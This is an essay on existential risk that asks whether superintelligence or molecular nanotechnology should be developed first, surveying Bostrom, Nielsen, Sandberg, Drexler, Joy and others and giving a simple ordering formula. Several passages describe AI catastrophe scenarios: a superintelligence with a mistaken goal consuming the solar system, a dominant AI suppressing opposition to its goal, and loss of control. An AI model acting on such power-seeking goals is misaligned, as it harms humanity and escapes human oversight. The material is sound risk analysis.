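# Which of two risky technologies should come first when each reduces the other's dangers

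## The question and the terms it needs

Some emerging technologies are dangerous but would also protect people from the dangers of another technology. The total chance of a catastrophe may then depend on which arrives first, and the people who fund, regulate or carry out research may have some influence over the order. Which should come first is a question in the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology, neither of which has been built, have served as an example for more than twenty years. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Molecular nanotechnology is proposed machinery that would build objects atom by atom, possibly including copies of itself.

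In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that mature nanotechnology would let someone build self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that feed on dirt or other organic matter. If released, they could eat, poison or burn the biosphere, or block out sunlight. Bostrom thought such a robot would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so he expected a period when the weapon exists without a defence. Regulators would have trouble detecting the work because it needs neither rare isotopes nor large factories. States with nanotechnology might also enter an arms race in which each has a strong reason to strike first. Bostrom worried less about accidents than about malicious use, because engineers can leave out self-replication or make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild.

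Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe through a mistake in its goals. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

A superintelligence that arrived safely, though, could speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and a working defence. Bostrom thought that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, except possibly by making whole brain emulation much easier. An emulation (Bostrom's word is "upload") is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does, and some people might prefer to reach superintelligence that way. But he warns in the same paper that one emulated person might enhance himself far beyond everyone else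 and impose his preferences on the world. Because he expected superintelligence to do more to reduce the dangers of nanotechnology than the reverse, Bostrom concluded that superintelligence should come first. Later writers have disputed this conclusion.

### When the order is a real question

People face a hard choice about which of two technologies should come first only if both are dangerous, at least one protects against the other, and someone can change the order.

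A protective technology that poses no danger of its own, such as a vaccine, is a pure safeguard, and people seldom dispute that it should come before the thing it guards against. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages, and argues that the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. His present-day example is encryption. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are working to put resistant methods in place before such a machine exists.

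Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) points out that even a vaccine can become a weapon if its owners deny it to some group, and mentions reports of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox while relying on their own immunity. This somewhat weakens Sandberg's counterfactual, which depends on who would have received the vaccines. Nielsen still counts vaccines as protective overall, but he is less sure about missile defence. Although Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles looked like a safeguard, many analysts argued that a country with less to fear from retaliation would be more likely to strike first.

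With superintelligence and nanotechnology the difficulty is plainer. Whoever hurries the protective technology also hurries its dangers, and "safeguard first" no longer settles anything.

Nobody can choose the order in which some technologies arrive. The telegraph could not precede a supply of electricity, and Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that heavier-than-air flying machines would have to wait for motors with enough force for their weight. The order is less fixed for others. Sandberg notes that many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, and that some lie unused long after people understand them, until somebody invests. It is less clear whether a society can deliberately delay or give up a powerful technology. A contribution to Verfassungsblog treats the answer as crucial to deciding what the law should aim at.

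### Step risk, state risk and mitigation

State risks and step risks respond differently to delay. A state risk accumulates as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. The usual example is a large asteroid hitting the Earth, which is more likely over thirty years than over twenty. A step risk, also called a transition risk, is the one-off chance of catastrophe when a technology arrives. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes the distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and treats the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk, because afterwards either the catastrophe has happened or a safe superintelligence exists to prevent other catastrophes.

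A state risk accumulates over time. If the chance of catastrophe is *s* in each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. At 0.1 percent a year, 50 years give 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 percent, and a century gives about 9.5 percent. (The first figure is slightly below 5 percent because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived the years before.) A step risk of 5 percent is about as large as the 50-year risk, but the world faces it once, and changing the date does not by itself change the risk. People may use the time beforehand to learn to handle the technology, or they may slide into a race that makes its arrival more dangerous. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, there is therefore always some reason to end a state risk soon, but no general presumption for or against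 postponing a step risk.

The 0.1 percent figure is only an illustration. Using estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2020, McAleese put the total present state risk at about 0.003 percent a year, with nuclear war and climate change each at roughly 1 in 1,000 per century. Bostrom also considers the state risks of the world before advanced AI low compared with the step risk of AI itself, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading guide to his 2014 book.

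These totals depend heavily on how each danger is classified. McAleese counts engineered pandemics as a step risk that comes with synthetic biology. But once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, the danger recurs every year, as a state risk does. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the century, or roughly 0.034 percent a year if spread evenly. Counting it as a state risk makes the total annual state risk more than ten times as high, and waiting correspondingly riskier. Many technologies carry both kinds of risk. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which was a step risk, at least given what they knew at the time. The nuclear arsenals that followed have been a state risk ever since.

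Mitigation is the fraction by which the safe arrival of one technology cuts the step risk of another. If nanotechnology would carry a step risk of 10 percent if it arrived today, and superintelligence has a mitigation of 0.8 on it, the risk would be 2 percent in a world that already has safe superintelligence. Mitigation can also be negative, and a value of −0.5 would raise the risk to 15 percent. Nielsen raises this possibility as an objection to Bostrom's hope that superintelligence would shorten the vulnerable period. He writes that superintelligence simply makes the situation worse if it helps the makers of replicators more than the makers of defences.

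If neither technology mitigates the other's risk, the order of two fixed step risks makes no difference. Risks of 10 percent and 5 percent leave a chance of 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, of getting through both, whichever comes first. An argument for one order must therefore rest on mitigation or on something that changes with time, either the state risk that accumulates in the meantime or the preparation people manage to do.

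### Three ways to change an order

Bostrom's 2002 paper named the general strategy differential technological development, which he defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack, because a technology that many share is extremely hard to contain. Sandberg later stated the strategy this way: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing."

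The definition gives a government guidance on vaccines and bioweapons, but much less on a technology that is both dangerous and beneficial, since it seems to imply both slowing that technology down and speeding it up. Nielsen reports that some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, since they might help humans keep up with AI, while others find them just as obviously offensive, since a company or government might use them to dominate individuals. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting; Nielsen suspects that few people today would. He wonders whether the change reflects which danger people happened to be worrying about at the time. So differential technological development is best understood as a method for carrying out a preference about order that has to come from elsewhere.

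The most direct way to change the order in which two technologies arrive is to speed up the one that should come first. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their goals forward by a decade or more, though they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and were driven by national rivalry. Solar power is a more peaceful precedent. After long public and private support, the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total shipped. Acceleration also needs little agreement, since one willing funder can be enough to start a project. Speeding up a technology that only reduces risk has nearly no downside. Speeding up superintelligence so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies, which McAleese calls the "reordering" strategy, has a drawback he identifies. It leaves less time to make AI safe, and that loss may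 cancel the benefit.

Slowing the other technology down avoids that drawback, because the one that should come first keeps its original date and its period of preparation. The means range from funding cuts to a moratorium, an agreed halt to a line of work for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Slowing a technology is harder when many groups can develop it. Sandberg describes what he and his co-authors call the unilateralist's curse: if any one group can take a step with global consequences, and groups judge its merits independently, then the more groups there are, the likelier it is that one misjudges and goes ahead. Bostrom had a related worry about bans on self-replicating machines, arguing that a single breach could be terminal. Nielsen finds this too dismissive of partial measures and compares bans to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still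 worth having. Both can be right, because an imperfect ban cannot protect permanently against a technology that needs only one release to destroy everything, but if it holds for ten years while others build a defence, the defence comes first.

Another approach is to develop a technology but withhold its use. Bostrom imagined a case in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a general machine for making things to atomic precision. Other laboratories are close behind, and designs for dangerous replicators may already be on the internet. He proposed a temporary limit on what people may do with assemblers, rather than a ban on the machines themselves, with thorough monitoring until reliable defences are in place. States that refused to join would face pressure and, in the last resort, force. This approach is the most demanding of the three for whoever guards the technology, because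 the capability already exists and a theft, a leak or a rival's success can suddenly end the arrangement.

### From whether to when

All of this assumes that both technologies will arrive. A society that could permanently do without one of them might prefer that to developing both in any order. Many writers on the subject set this option aside because of the technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg quotes from Bostrom (2009). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

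The claim concerns capabilities, so it does not predict that someone will build every conceivable machine; Sandberg remarks that there are far too many possible combinations of parts for that. Under the conjecture, early choices may still shape technology for a long time, but not permanently. The conjecture also does not predict when a capability will arrive. Charles Babbage conceived his mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and the workshops of his day could probably have made the parts, but builders completed most of it only in 1991. The capability did arrive, as the conjecture predicts, but it took more than a century and a half for reasons that had little to do with what was technically possible.

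If the conjecture is true, refusing a dangerous technology only postpones it, and the open questions are when it will arrive, what will come before it, and what the world will be like by then. Bostrom had already reasoned this way about superintelligence in 2002, describing its dangers as ones "that we will have to face at some point no matter what". If the conjecture is false, lasting abstention is a real alternative to developing the two technologies in either order. Sandberg sees good reason for a coordinated effort to stop the conjecture from coming true, because some of the capabilities it covers could end the world. Past attempts to restrict technologies offer a partial test of the conjecture.

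Different parts of the question need different evidence. Argument can identify which considerations favor which order, but rarely how much each one matters. A formal model assigns sizes to these considerations, so its users can find the level of mitigation or annual state risk at which the better order changes, though the inputs are mostly guesses. Experiments measure how much existing AI systems help attackers and defenders in biology and computer security. The results are evidence about whether AI reduces or increases the dangers in those fields, but only for AI short of superintelligence. Whether anyone can change the order is a historical question. Case histories of limits that scientists, governments and companies have set show who agreed, who broke the agreement and how long the restraint lasted. But a few selected cases can support almost any conclusion, so estimating how often restraint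 lasts, and under what conditions, requires comparing many technologies, including those that nobody managed to hold back.

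## Arguments for one order or another

The engineer K. Eric Drexler considered a version of the question in *Engines of Creation* (1986), sixteen years before Bostrom, with a single technology that supplies both the weapon and the defence. He supposed that some government or group of governments, which he called the leading force, would be the first to develop general-purpose assemblers, and he asked what it ought to do. Above all, he thought, it must not release a dangerous replicator into a world without defences. But the defenders would need assemblers to build those defences, so dangerous replicators would become possible before any protection against them existed. They would also be far simpler to design than the defences, as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Engineers could do some of the design work in advance, but Drexler doubted that this would close the gap.

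Since the defence could not come first, Drexler proposed to keep the weapon in one place until the defence was ready. The leading force would work with replicators behind several walls, or in laboratories in space. It would build in counters that stop a replicator after a fixed number of copies, and spare copies of the instructions so that the machines could not mutate and evolve. Drexler considered accidents easier to prevent than theft, because thieves, unlike simple replicators, are intelligent. To make theft less tempting, the leading force would hand out limited assemblers, which make only certain products and copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Its rivals would then have less reason to develop general assemblers of their own. The plan works only while the lead lasts, and it leaves everyone else dependent on the leader's good behaviour. Drexler wrote that people must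 not let an oppressive state develop the technology first.

Bostrom adopted this diagnosis in 2002, along with Drexler's term "active shield" for a worldwide nanotechnological immune system. But he looked outside nanotechnology for a way to shorten the period without a shield.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom's argument rests on three claims.

1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later, so people will have to face its dangers whatever else they do first.
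2. A superintelligence that arrived safely would greatly reduce the risk from nanotechnology.
3. Nanotechnology that arrived safely would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence.

A year later, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made the comparison more plainly. A society that gets superintelligence first may avoid the risk from nanotechnology. If it gets nanotechnology first, it has to survive the risk from nanotechnology and then face the risk from superintelligence as well. Since it faces the risk from superintelligence in either order, only the risk from nanotechnology differs. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

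The risk from superintelligence cancels out of the comparison only if it is about the same whether superintelligence comes early or late. If people use the intervening years to learn how to control it, an early arrival is more dangerous, and the comparison has to include that added risk. Developing superintelligence "with great care" then conflicts with developing it "as soon as possible", and Bostrom gave no rule for trading one against the other.

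The claim that superintelligence is coming anyway supports hurrying to build it only if nanotechnology is coming too, and soon enough that nanotechnology would otherwise arrive first. If nanotechnology is a century away, hurrying gives no added protection from it. Nobody has yet built a general assembler, and superintelligence may well come first, as Bostrom wanted, without anyone arranging it.

Biology is a more pressing case, because many of the tools already exist. Bostrom feared a virus that combines long latency with high mortality. To illustrate the danger, he described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. They quickly published the work. He thought that medicine based on nanotechnology might eventually end the worry about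 biological weapons. This complicates his own ordering, since delaying nanotechnology would also delay that protection.

In 2002 Bostrom mentioned that superintelligence could reduce other risks by advising on policy and by speeding up research, which would bring the shield sooner. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds that it would virtually eliminate risks from nature, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. This added benefit is a weak reason to hurry. According to Bostrom's 2002 paper, a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, and one that could cause human extinction would probably have to be larger.

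Faster research would not be enough against nanotechnology either. Bostrom pointed out that an arms race could follow even if the defences came before the first dangerous replicators, just as the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it. To remove this danger, a superintelligence or its owners would have to restrain states as well as advise them. Bostrom thought they might be able to, because the first superintelligence could be powerful enough to stop anyone who opposed its main goal. So his argument needs a large reduction in risk that seems to require a dominant power, and a dominant power with bad goals would be the worst outcome.

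Nanotechnology may increase the risk from superintelligence, rather than just do little to reduce it. Bostrom said in an interview that nanotechnology research could lead to better computing hardware and so to faster development of AI, according to notes by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015). This kind of link, where work on one technology makes another arrive sooner, is called a technology coupling.

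Hardware affects safety as well as speed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, which summarises a chapter of the 2014 book, Bostrom expects abundant hardware to let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. The resulting system may then improve very fast by using a large stock of spare computing power, leaving people less time to respond. Cheap hardware also gives small projects a better chance, and he expects these to be less concerned with safety. One possible benefit is that a fast rise makes a single dominant project more likely and a contest among many less likely, but overall he judged more hardware to be bad. If he is right, the hardware that nanotechnology provides would make superintelligence more dangerous. That strengthens the case against putting nanotechnology first, but it does not show that anyone should hurry superintelligence, because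 delaying nanotechnology would serve just as well.

### Objections to hurrying superintelligence

Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help the makers of replicators more than the makers of defences. This is a particular problem for Bostrom, who thought a replicator would be easier to develop than a shield. If many groups get equally capable AI at about the same time, and each group's research speeds up by the same factor, the makers of replicators still finish first. The gap between the first replicator and the shield gets shorter, but so does the time governments have to agree on controls.

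Bostrom's answer has to be that the groups will not be equal. If one superintelligence is far ahead of all others, its owners can finish the shield, or prevent anyone else from building replicators, before attackers have comparable help. Whether AI favours attackers may then matter little. The danger then lies in the goals of the leading system and of the people who made it. Bostrom himself warned that well-meaning programmers might make a mistake in the system's goals, or that its creators might build it to serve only themselves. Drexler thought that advanced AI could be trustworthy if it consisted of many independently designed parts that check one another, and he wanted people to use intelligent machines "to check and balance one another". This would guard against a single mistaken goal, but it gives up the overwhelming lead on which Bostrom's answer depends.

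A related objection is that a technology can raise a risk before it lowers it. Even if superintelligence would end the danger of pandemics, the danger might be higher in the years before it arrives than it would have been without AI. An AI system that helps a person choose a pathogen and correct laboratory mistakes could be useful to an attacker long before AI can protect the whole population. The attacker may need only one laboratory and one success, while defenders have to detect the outbreak, design, test and manufacture a drug or vaccine, and get it to people in many countries, and faster design helps with only part of that.

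Supporters of an early superintelligence can reply that the increase is temporary, and that moving faster makes it shorter. Developers can also block dangerous requests, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers order. Experiments have begun to measure how much present AI systems help attackers, but they cannot settle how long the dangerous period will last. Its length matters because a modest increase that lasts for twenty years may do more harm than a large one that lasts for two. Even if speeding up AI shortens the period, it does not obviously help, because hospitals and vaccine factories do not speed up at the same rate.

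McAleese found that his "reordering" strategy has a drawback, which is that it leaves less time to make superintelligence safe. By 2014 Bostrom gave this drawback much more weight than he had in 2002. In the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, he treats the earlier arrival of machine intelligence as probably bad, because he judges the danger of waiting to be low compared with the danger of the arrival itself. In the 2015 interview, however, he considered adding 100 talented people to AI safety research and another 100 to AI development. He judged that this would substantially reduce existential risk on net, even if faster AI was harmful in itself, because the safety field was so much smaller and would grow by a far greater proportion. This reasoning depends on the sizes of the fields in 2015, since adding 100 people to a larger safety field would increase it by a smaller proportion.

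Waiting longer for AI gives more time to prepare for it, but the wait may be more dangerous than it looks. *Superintelligence 27* reports an argument for this by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. At least one step between the formation of a star and the spread of a civilisation through space must therefore be extremely hard to get past, an obstacle known as the Great Filter. If it lies in humanity's future, something usually destroys or halts civilisations at about the present stage. A runaway AI that spreads through space is a poor candidate, because it would be as visible as a spreading civilisation. So, on this argument, other dangers deserve more weight, especially those that come before AI.

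The reasoning is clever, but it should count for little in decisions about funding or regulation. The hard step may be the origin of life, which we have already passed. One reader of the summary objected that an AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet, so the empty sky does not rule out AI as the danger. Another thought the known dangers were not deadly enough to account for much of the filter. The argument therefore depends on unknown dangers, and it is hard to see why getting superintelligence sooner would be the best protection against them.

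Another option is to delay both technologies. Bostrom compared two orders in 2003, but a society that can slow nanotechnology may also be able to slow superintelligence. It could then study both, and build institutions to control them, before it had to take either risk. Delay is also easier to reverse, since a government can lift restrictions later but cannot easily take back a technology that has spread.

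Bostrom replied in 2002 that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, at least if it needs neither rare materials nor large factories. A delay that binds only careful developers lets careless ones take the lead. Any delay also prolongs the state risks of the present world. Another reply depends on whose interests count. *Superintelligence 27* contrasts an impersonal perspective, which gives people who might live in the future as much weight as present people, with a "person-affecting" one, which gives priority to present people. Most people alive now will die within a century unless medicine changes greatly, and advanced technology might save them, so delay is very bad from their point of view. The reading guide adds that once there is a reasonable chance of much longer lives, people alive now have more to lose in a catastrophe and should also become more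 careful.

Bostrom has since proposed a compromise on timing, which Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises. He would move quickly until AI reaches roughly human-level generality, then delay full deployment, often for months or a few years. Safety researchers could study the real system during the delay, but this is also when its owner has most to gain by going ahead and when rivals may be close behind.

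### Whole brain emulation before AI

Some people who accept that superintelligence will come would still prefer a different route to it, such as whole brain emulation. Bostrom described how this might work in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass these through an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between the nerve cells and combine the map with models of how each type of cell works, and a powerful computer would run the result. In his view, this would take very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

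An emulated person might be easier to control than an artificial mind. *Superintelligence 27* lists three possible advantages, along with a doubt about each.

People have long experience of how human minds behave, so an emulation of a human brain might hold fewer surprises than an AI. But its owners could modify it, and nobody has experience of modified human minds. An AI might also be easier to understand than a brain, because its programmers could design it to be understood.

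An emulation might inherit human values, which would avoid the problem of specifying good goals for a machine. But inheriting those values may require a more accurate copy than useful work does, and companies have a reason to stop at a cruder copy if it is already profitable. The Conversation article also suggests that early versions would probably be distorted human-like minds. Even accurate copies would have human failings, and Bostrom was not sure that human nature is a good pattern for something very powerful.

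Finally, if emulation came first, the change to a world with superhuman minds might be slower, because emulations would be faster and more numerous than people without being better thinkers. A slow change leaves time to correct mistakes. It also gives several groups time to catch up, which could lead to a world of many competing powers, and Bostrom considered that dangerous too. The reading guide expresses doubt that the change would be slower, since emulation may advance abruptly.

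Even if all these hopes come true, somebody, perhaps the emulations themselves, may still go on to build artificial superintelligence. The world would then pass through a second transition with its own step risk. Bostrom gives reasons why that transition might be safer than it would have been without emulations. The minds in charge would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have a smaller advantage over them, which would probably make it easier to control. If these minds were also cleverer than ordinary people, they might do better work on AI safety. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without a race.

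But developing emulation first means going through two transitions, and either could go wrong. The combined risk is lower than the risk of going straight to AI only if emulations reduce the risk of the later AI transition by more than the emulation transition adds. In the summary, Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the effect is unclear once the second is included.

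Technology coupling raises a different difficulty, which is that funding emulation may not produce emulation first. Scientists must learn how the brain's parts work in order to copy it, and programmers could use a few of those principles to build neuromorphic AI, which resembles no particular person. Bostrom's article says this would probably happen before the work on emulation had produced even a crude emulation. He considered neuromorphic AI a bad route because engineers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. He preferred an approach based on mathematical principles, which would be more likely to force its builders to understand their system. In the Open Philanthropy interview, he similarly said that mapping the connections of a human brain might speed up AI and push it in the neuromorphic direction, but was fairly unlikely to lead to emulation.

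A funder who wants emulation first could therefore end up with AI first. According to *Superintelligence 27*, promoting emulation still makes sense if the funder doubts that ordinary people can solve the problem of controlling AI, and worries relatively little about neuromorphic AI, the second transition and a world of many powers. The two technologies also need to be close in time, since otherwise extra money is unlikely to change which comes first. That last condition looks hard to meet now. Developers have built very capable AI from artificial neural networks without a map of the brain, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Emulation could probably come first only if governments held AI back for a long time.

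Nanotechnology would make emulation easier, so someone convinced that emulation is the only safe route might want nanotechnology first, then emulation, then AI. But the world would then have to survive nanotechnology without a superintelligence to help, which is what Bostrom wanted to avoid.

### Enhanced people before AI

Another proposal is to make people more intelligent before they build machines that surpass them. In The Conversation, Bostrom called this perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence. He proposed using genetic engineering, along with better institutions to raise people's collective wisdom. The enhanced people's task would be to manage the transition to superintelligent machines competently. He did not expect them to keep up with the machines, because the physical limits on computers are far beyond those of any biological brain.

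Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a more urgent case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will lose control of it, and that everyone will die as a result. They want an international halt to the work. Since a halt would not solve the problem of control, they also hope that biotechnology could make some people intelligent enough to solve it. On this view, enhancement has to come first because the people now working on the problem are not able to solve it.

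One objection to developing human enhancement before AI is that it would speed up AI development as well as safety research. Bostrom acknowledges that enhancement would "hasten the day when machines overtake us", because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, but he still thinks enhancement is probably worthwhile. The best reason for agreeing with him is that safety research may depend more on intelligence than AI development does. AI developers can make progress by trial and error and with bigger computers, while safety researchers may have to foresee a fatal mistake before anyone makes it. Enhancement would then speed up safety research more than AI development, but if it sped up both equally, the world would just face the same problem sooner. Higher intelligence also need not make people more cautious or less selfish, and an enhanced scientist can be just as keen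 to win a race to build AI.

It is also doubtful whether enhanced people could arrive in time. A child born in 2027 with a genetic advantage would be 23 in 2050. Researchers in a survey that Bostrom cited in 2014 gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by that year, though he stressed that it could come much sooner or much later. Before such a child could be born, geneticists would have to know which changes are safe and effective, and many scientists support strict limits on editing human embryos. Drugs or brain implants for adults might work sooner, but none yet gives the large improvement the argument requires.

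This objection is strong against anyone who hopes enhancement will win an open race with AI. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, because the halt they propose is supposed to provide the missing decades. Their plan therefore depends on whether governments could maintain a halt for that long. Without a lasting halt, funding enhancement would still have some value if AI progress turned out to be slow, but it would do little if progress was fast.

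In 2002 Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible", and in 2015 he still expected human enhancement to reduce existential risk. This position has changed less than his view of an early superintelligence. It fits his concern about step risks, because an enhanced society might better handle the arrival of any dangerous technology, including one nobody has yet thought of.

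### Disagreement about what is protective

All these proposals assume that someone can tell which technologies reduce risk. Nielsen thinks this is often much harder than advocates of differential technological development suppose, and his examples include brain-computer interfaces.

Missile defence is another ambiguous case. Besides making its owner readier to strike first, a shield might provoke a rival to act rashly before it is finished. The United States and the Soviet Union had limited such defences by treaty before Reagan proposed his. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is ambiguous in the opposite way, because it requires weapons built to destroy another country but is meant to keep anyone from starting a nuclear war.

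People disagree about whether geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, reduces risk or increases it. Nielsen quotes Bostrom's 2019 advice against developing forms of it that would let random individuals drastically change the Earth's climate. Others see geoengineering as a protection against climate change. Alan Robock, an expert on the effects of fine particles in the upper atmosphere, has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large population. There is a similar disagreement about surveillance. Bostrom listed it in 2002 as a technology that reduces risk, because it helps governments enforce rules. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and many people regard it as a tool of tyranny.

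The objection is strongest when a funder or a government labels a whole field, and weaker when they specify what the device does and who controls it. Bostrom's warning about geoengineering, for example, was limited to forms that would give power to individuals acting alone, so someone could agree with him and still favour a programme that needed the consent of many governments. But greater precision does not remove every disagreement, because even someone who understood a shield's engineering well could not be sure how Soviet leaders would react to it.

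Nielsen thinks the classification is clear for many present technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft, but difficult when it requires predicting the broad, long-run effects of a new one. He recommends that independent evaluators from different backgrounds keep revising their judgements, and he would like more historical studies of technologies whose consequences surprised people. He is also gradually coming to think it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to make other technologies safe, a prospect he calls unsettling. So Nielsen, a leading critic of the concept, does not rule out something close to Bostrom's original preference.

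A correct classification can still lead to a bad result. Bostrom told Open Philanthropy that if a donor funds a small area of biology that reduces risk, other donors may move their money to neighbouring areas that increase it. Nielsen adds that the approach relies on more technology to fix the problems technology causes. This shifts power toward the people who build and understand the new systems, and people who do not may reasonably object, even if the systems work.

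### Giving up whole lines of research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected the assumption that all these technologies have to arrive. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He proposed relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" where the resulting technologies are too dangerous, as quoted in an account of the essay published by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy. Under this policy, society would aim to have neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology, so it would not need to choose which should come first.

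Joy cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He also saw that somebody would have to check compliance, and he thought that for genetics, robotics and nanotechnology this would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. The precedent supports less than he needed, because the United States gave up a class of weapons while its scientists went on studying the microbes. Joy wanted limits on knowledge itself, which people pursue for medicine and profit as well as for war. Society would also lose the benefits of any field it gave up, including some defences. Researchers barred from studying dangerous viruses, for example, will find it harder to make vaccines against them.

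Kurzweil (2000) soon replied in *Promise and Peril* that the development of these technologies is inevitable and that the right response is ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In another early reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted human enhancement, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic". Bostrom objects more precisely that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where each breach does a little harm, but not for replicators.

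But whether restriction is impossible depends on the technology. Bostrom had in mind machines that need neither rare materials nor large factories. The most advanced computer chips, which developers use to train leading AI systems, are harder to make. Nielsen points out that one Dutch company, ASML, has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing them. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China. Nielsen believes that others could reproduce its equipment, though it might take them well over a decade, perhaps several. A government that wanted to restrain AI would therefore have something physical to control for some time, which it might not have with mature nanotechnology. If so, relinquishing superintelligence could be more practicable than relinquishing nanotechnology, the danger that superintelligence was supposed to prevent. This advantage would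 shrink if developers learned to do the same work with fewer or older chips.

Nielsen also doubts that large commercial potential guarantees a technology's success. Public opposition did not stop nuclear power as a whole, but he thinks it plausible that opposition made some types of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them. He says that whether this was good for humanity is a separate question. His example suggests that commercial potential depends partly on a society's choices. Joy's proposal may therefore be more feasible than his critics thought, at least as a way to cause a long delay. To work permanently, it would have to bind every government and every later generation, and a code of ethics for scientists seems a weak way to achieve that.

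### The facts in dispute

People in these debates mostly agree about what they want to avoid. Some differ over values, such as how to weigh people alive now against future generations, but much of the disagreement about order comes from different factual expectations.

One question is how long anyone can hold a technology back. If the answer is many decades, delaying both technologies or waiting for enhanced people becomes a serious policy option, and Joy's proposal deserves consideration. If restraint fails within a few years, the remaining choice is which technology should come first, or perhaps only whether to change the timing slightly.

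Another question is what people do with the extra time. Bostrom's original conclusion is plausible if superintelligence would be about as dangerous after ten more years. It is much weaker if safety research makes steady progress in those years, and stronger if they only add competitors. The value of the time also depends on how much state risk accumulates while people wait. Bostrom judged that risk to be low, but it would be higher if Amodei's argument is right.

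The best order also depends on how AI affects attack and defence, both before and after superintelligence arrives. One superintelligence with a long lead might suppress dangerous uses of biology and nanotechnology, but many similar systems controlled by different groups might spread those uses before anyone has a defence. Someone who believes superintelligence would eventually make the world safer can still oppose hurrying toward it if the years before it arrives are dangerous enough.

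The case for putting emulation or enhancement first depends on what else the research would speed up. Emulation first is a poor plan if brain research would produce neuromorphic AI before a working copy of a person. Enhancement should come first only if the enhanced people would arrive before advanced AI and would improve safety faster than they improve AI.

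## Models of order and timing, with numbers

Simple arithmetic can show which of these disagreements would change the order. Suppose technologies A and B will arrive one after the other. A has a step risk *a*, and B has a step risk *b*, when it arrives without the other's protection. A provides mitigation *mA* against B's risk, and B provides mitigation *mB* against A's risk. The rule below is derived from these definitions, not taken from a published model.

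### A rule for two technologies

With A first, the world has to survive A unprotected and then B at a reduced risk. The chance of getting through both is

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*(1 − *mA*)).

With B first, it is

(1 − *b*) × (1 − *a*(1 − *mB*)).

Multiplied out, each expression contains (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is the chance of surviving both technologies without any mitigation. Putting A first adds (1 − *a*) × *b* × *mA* to that chance, and putting B first adds (1 − *b*) × *a* × *mB*. Dividing both additions by (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) shows that A should come first if

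*mA* × *b*/(1 − *b*) > *mB* × *a*/(1 − *a*).

The case for putting A first is strong when A removes a large fraction of a large risk from the other technology. If each technology removes the same nonzero fraction of the other's risk, the less dangerous one should come first, because whichever comes first arrives without the other's protection.

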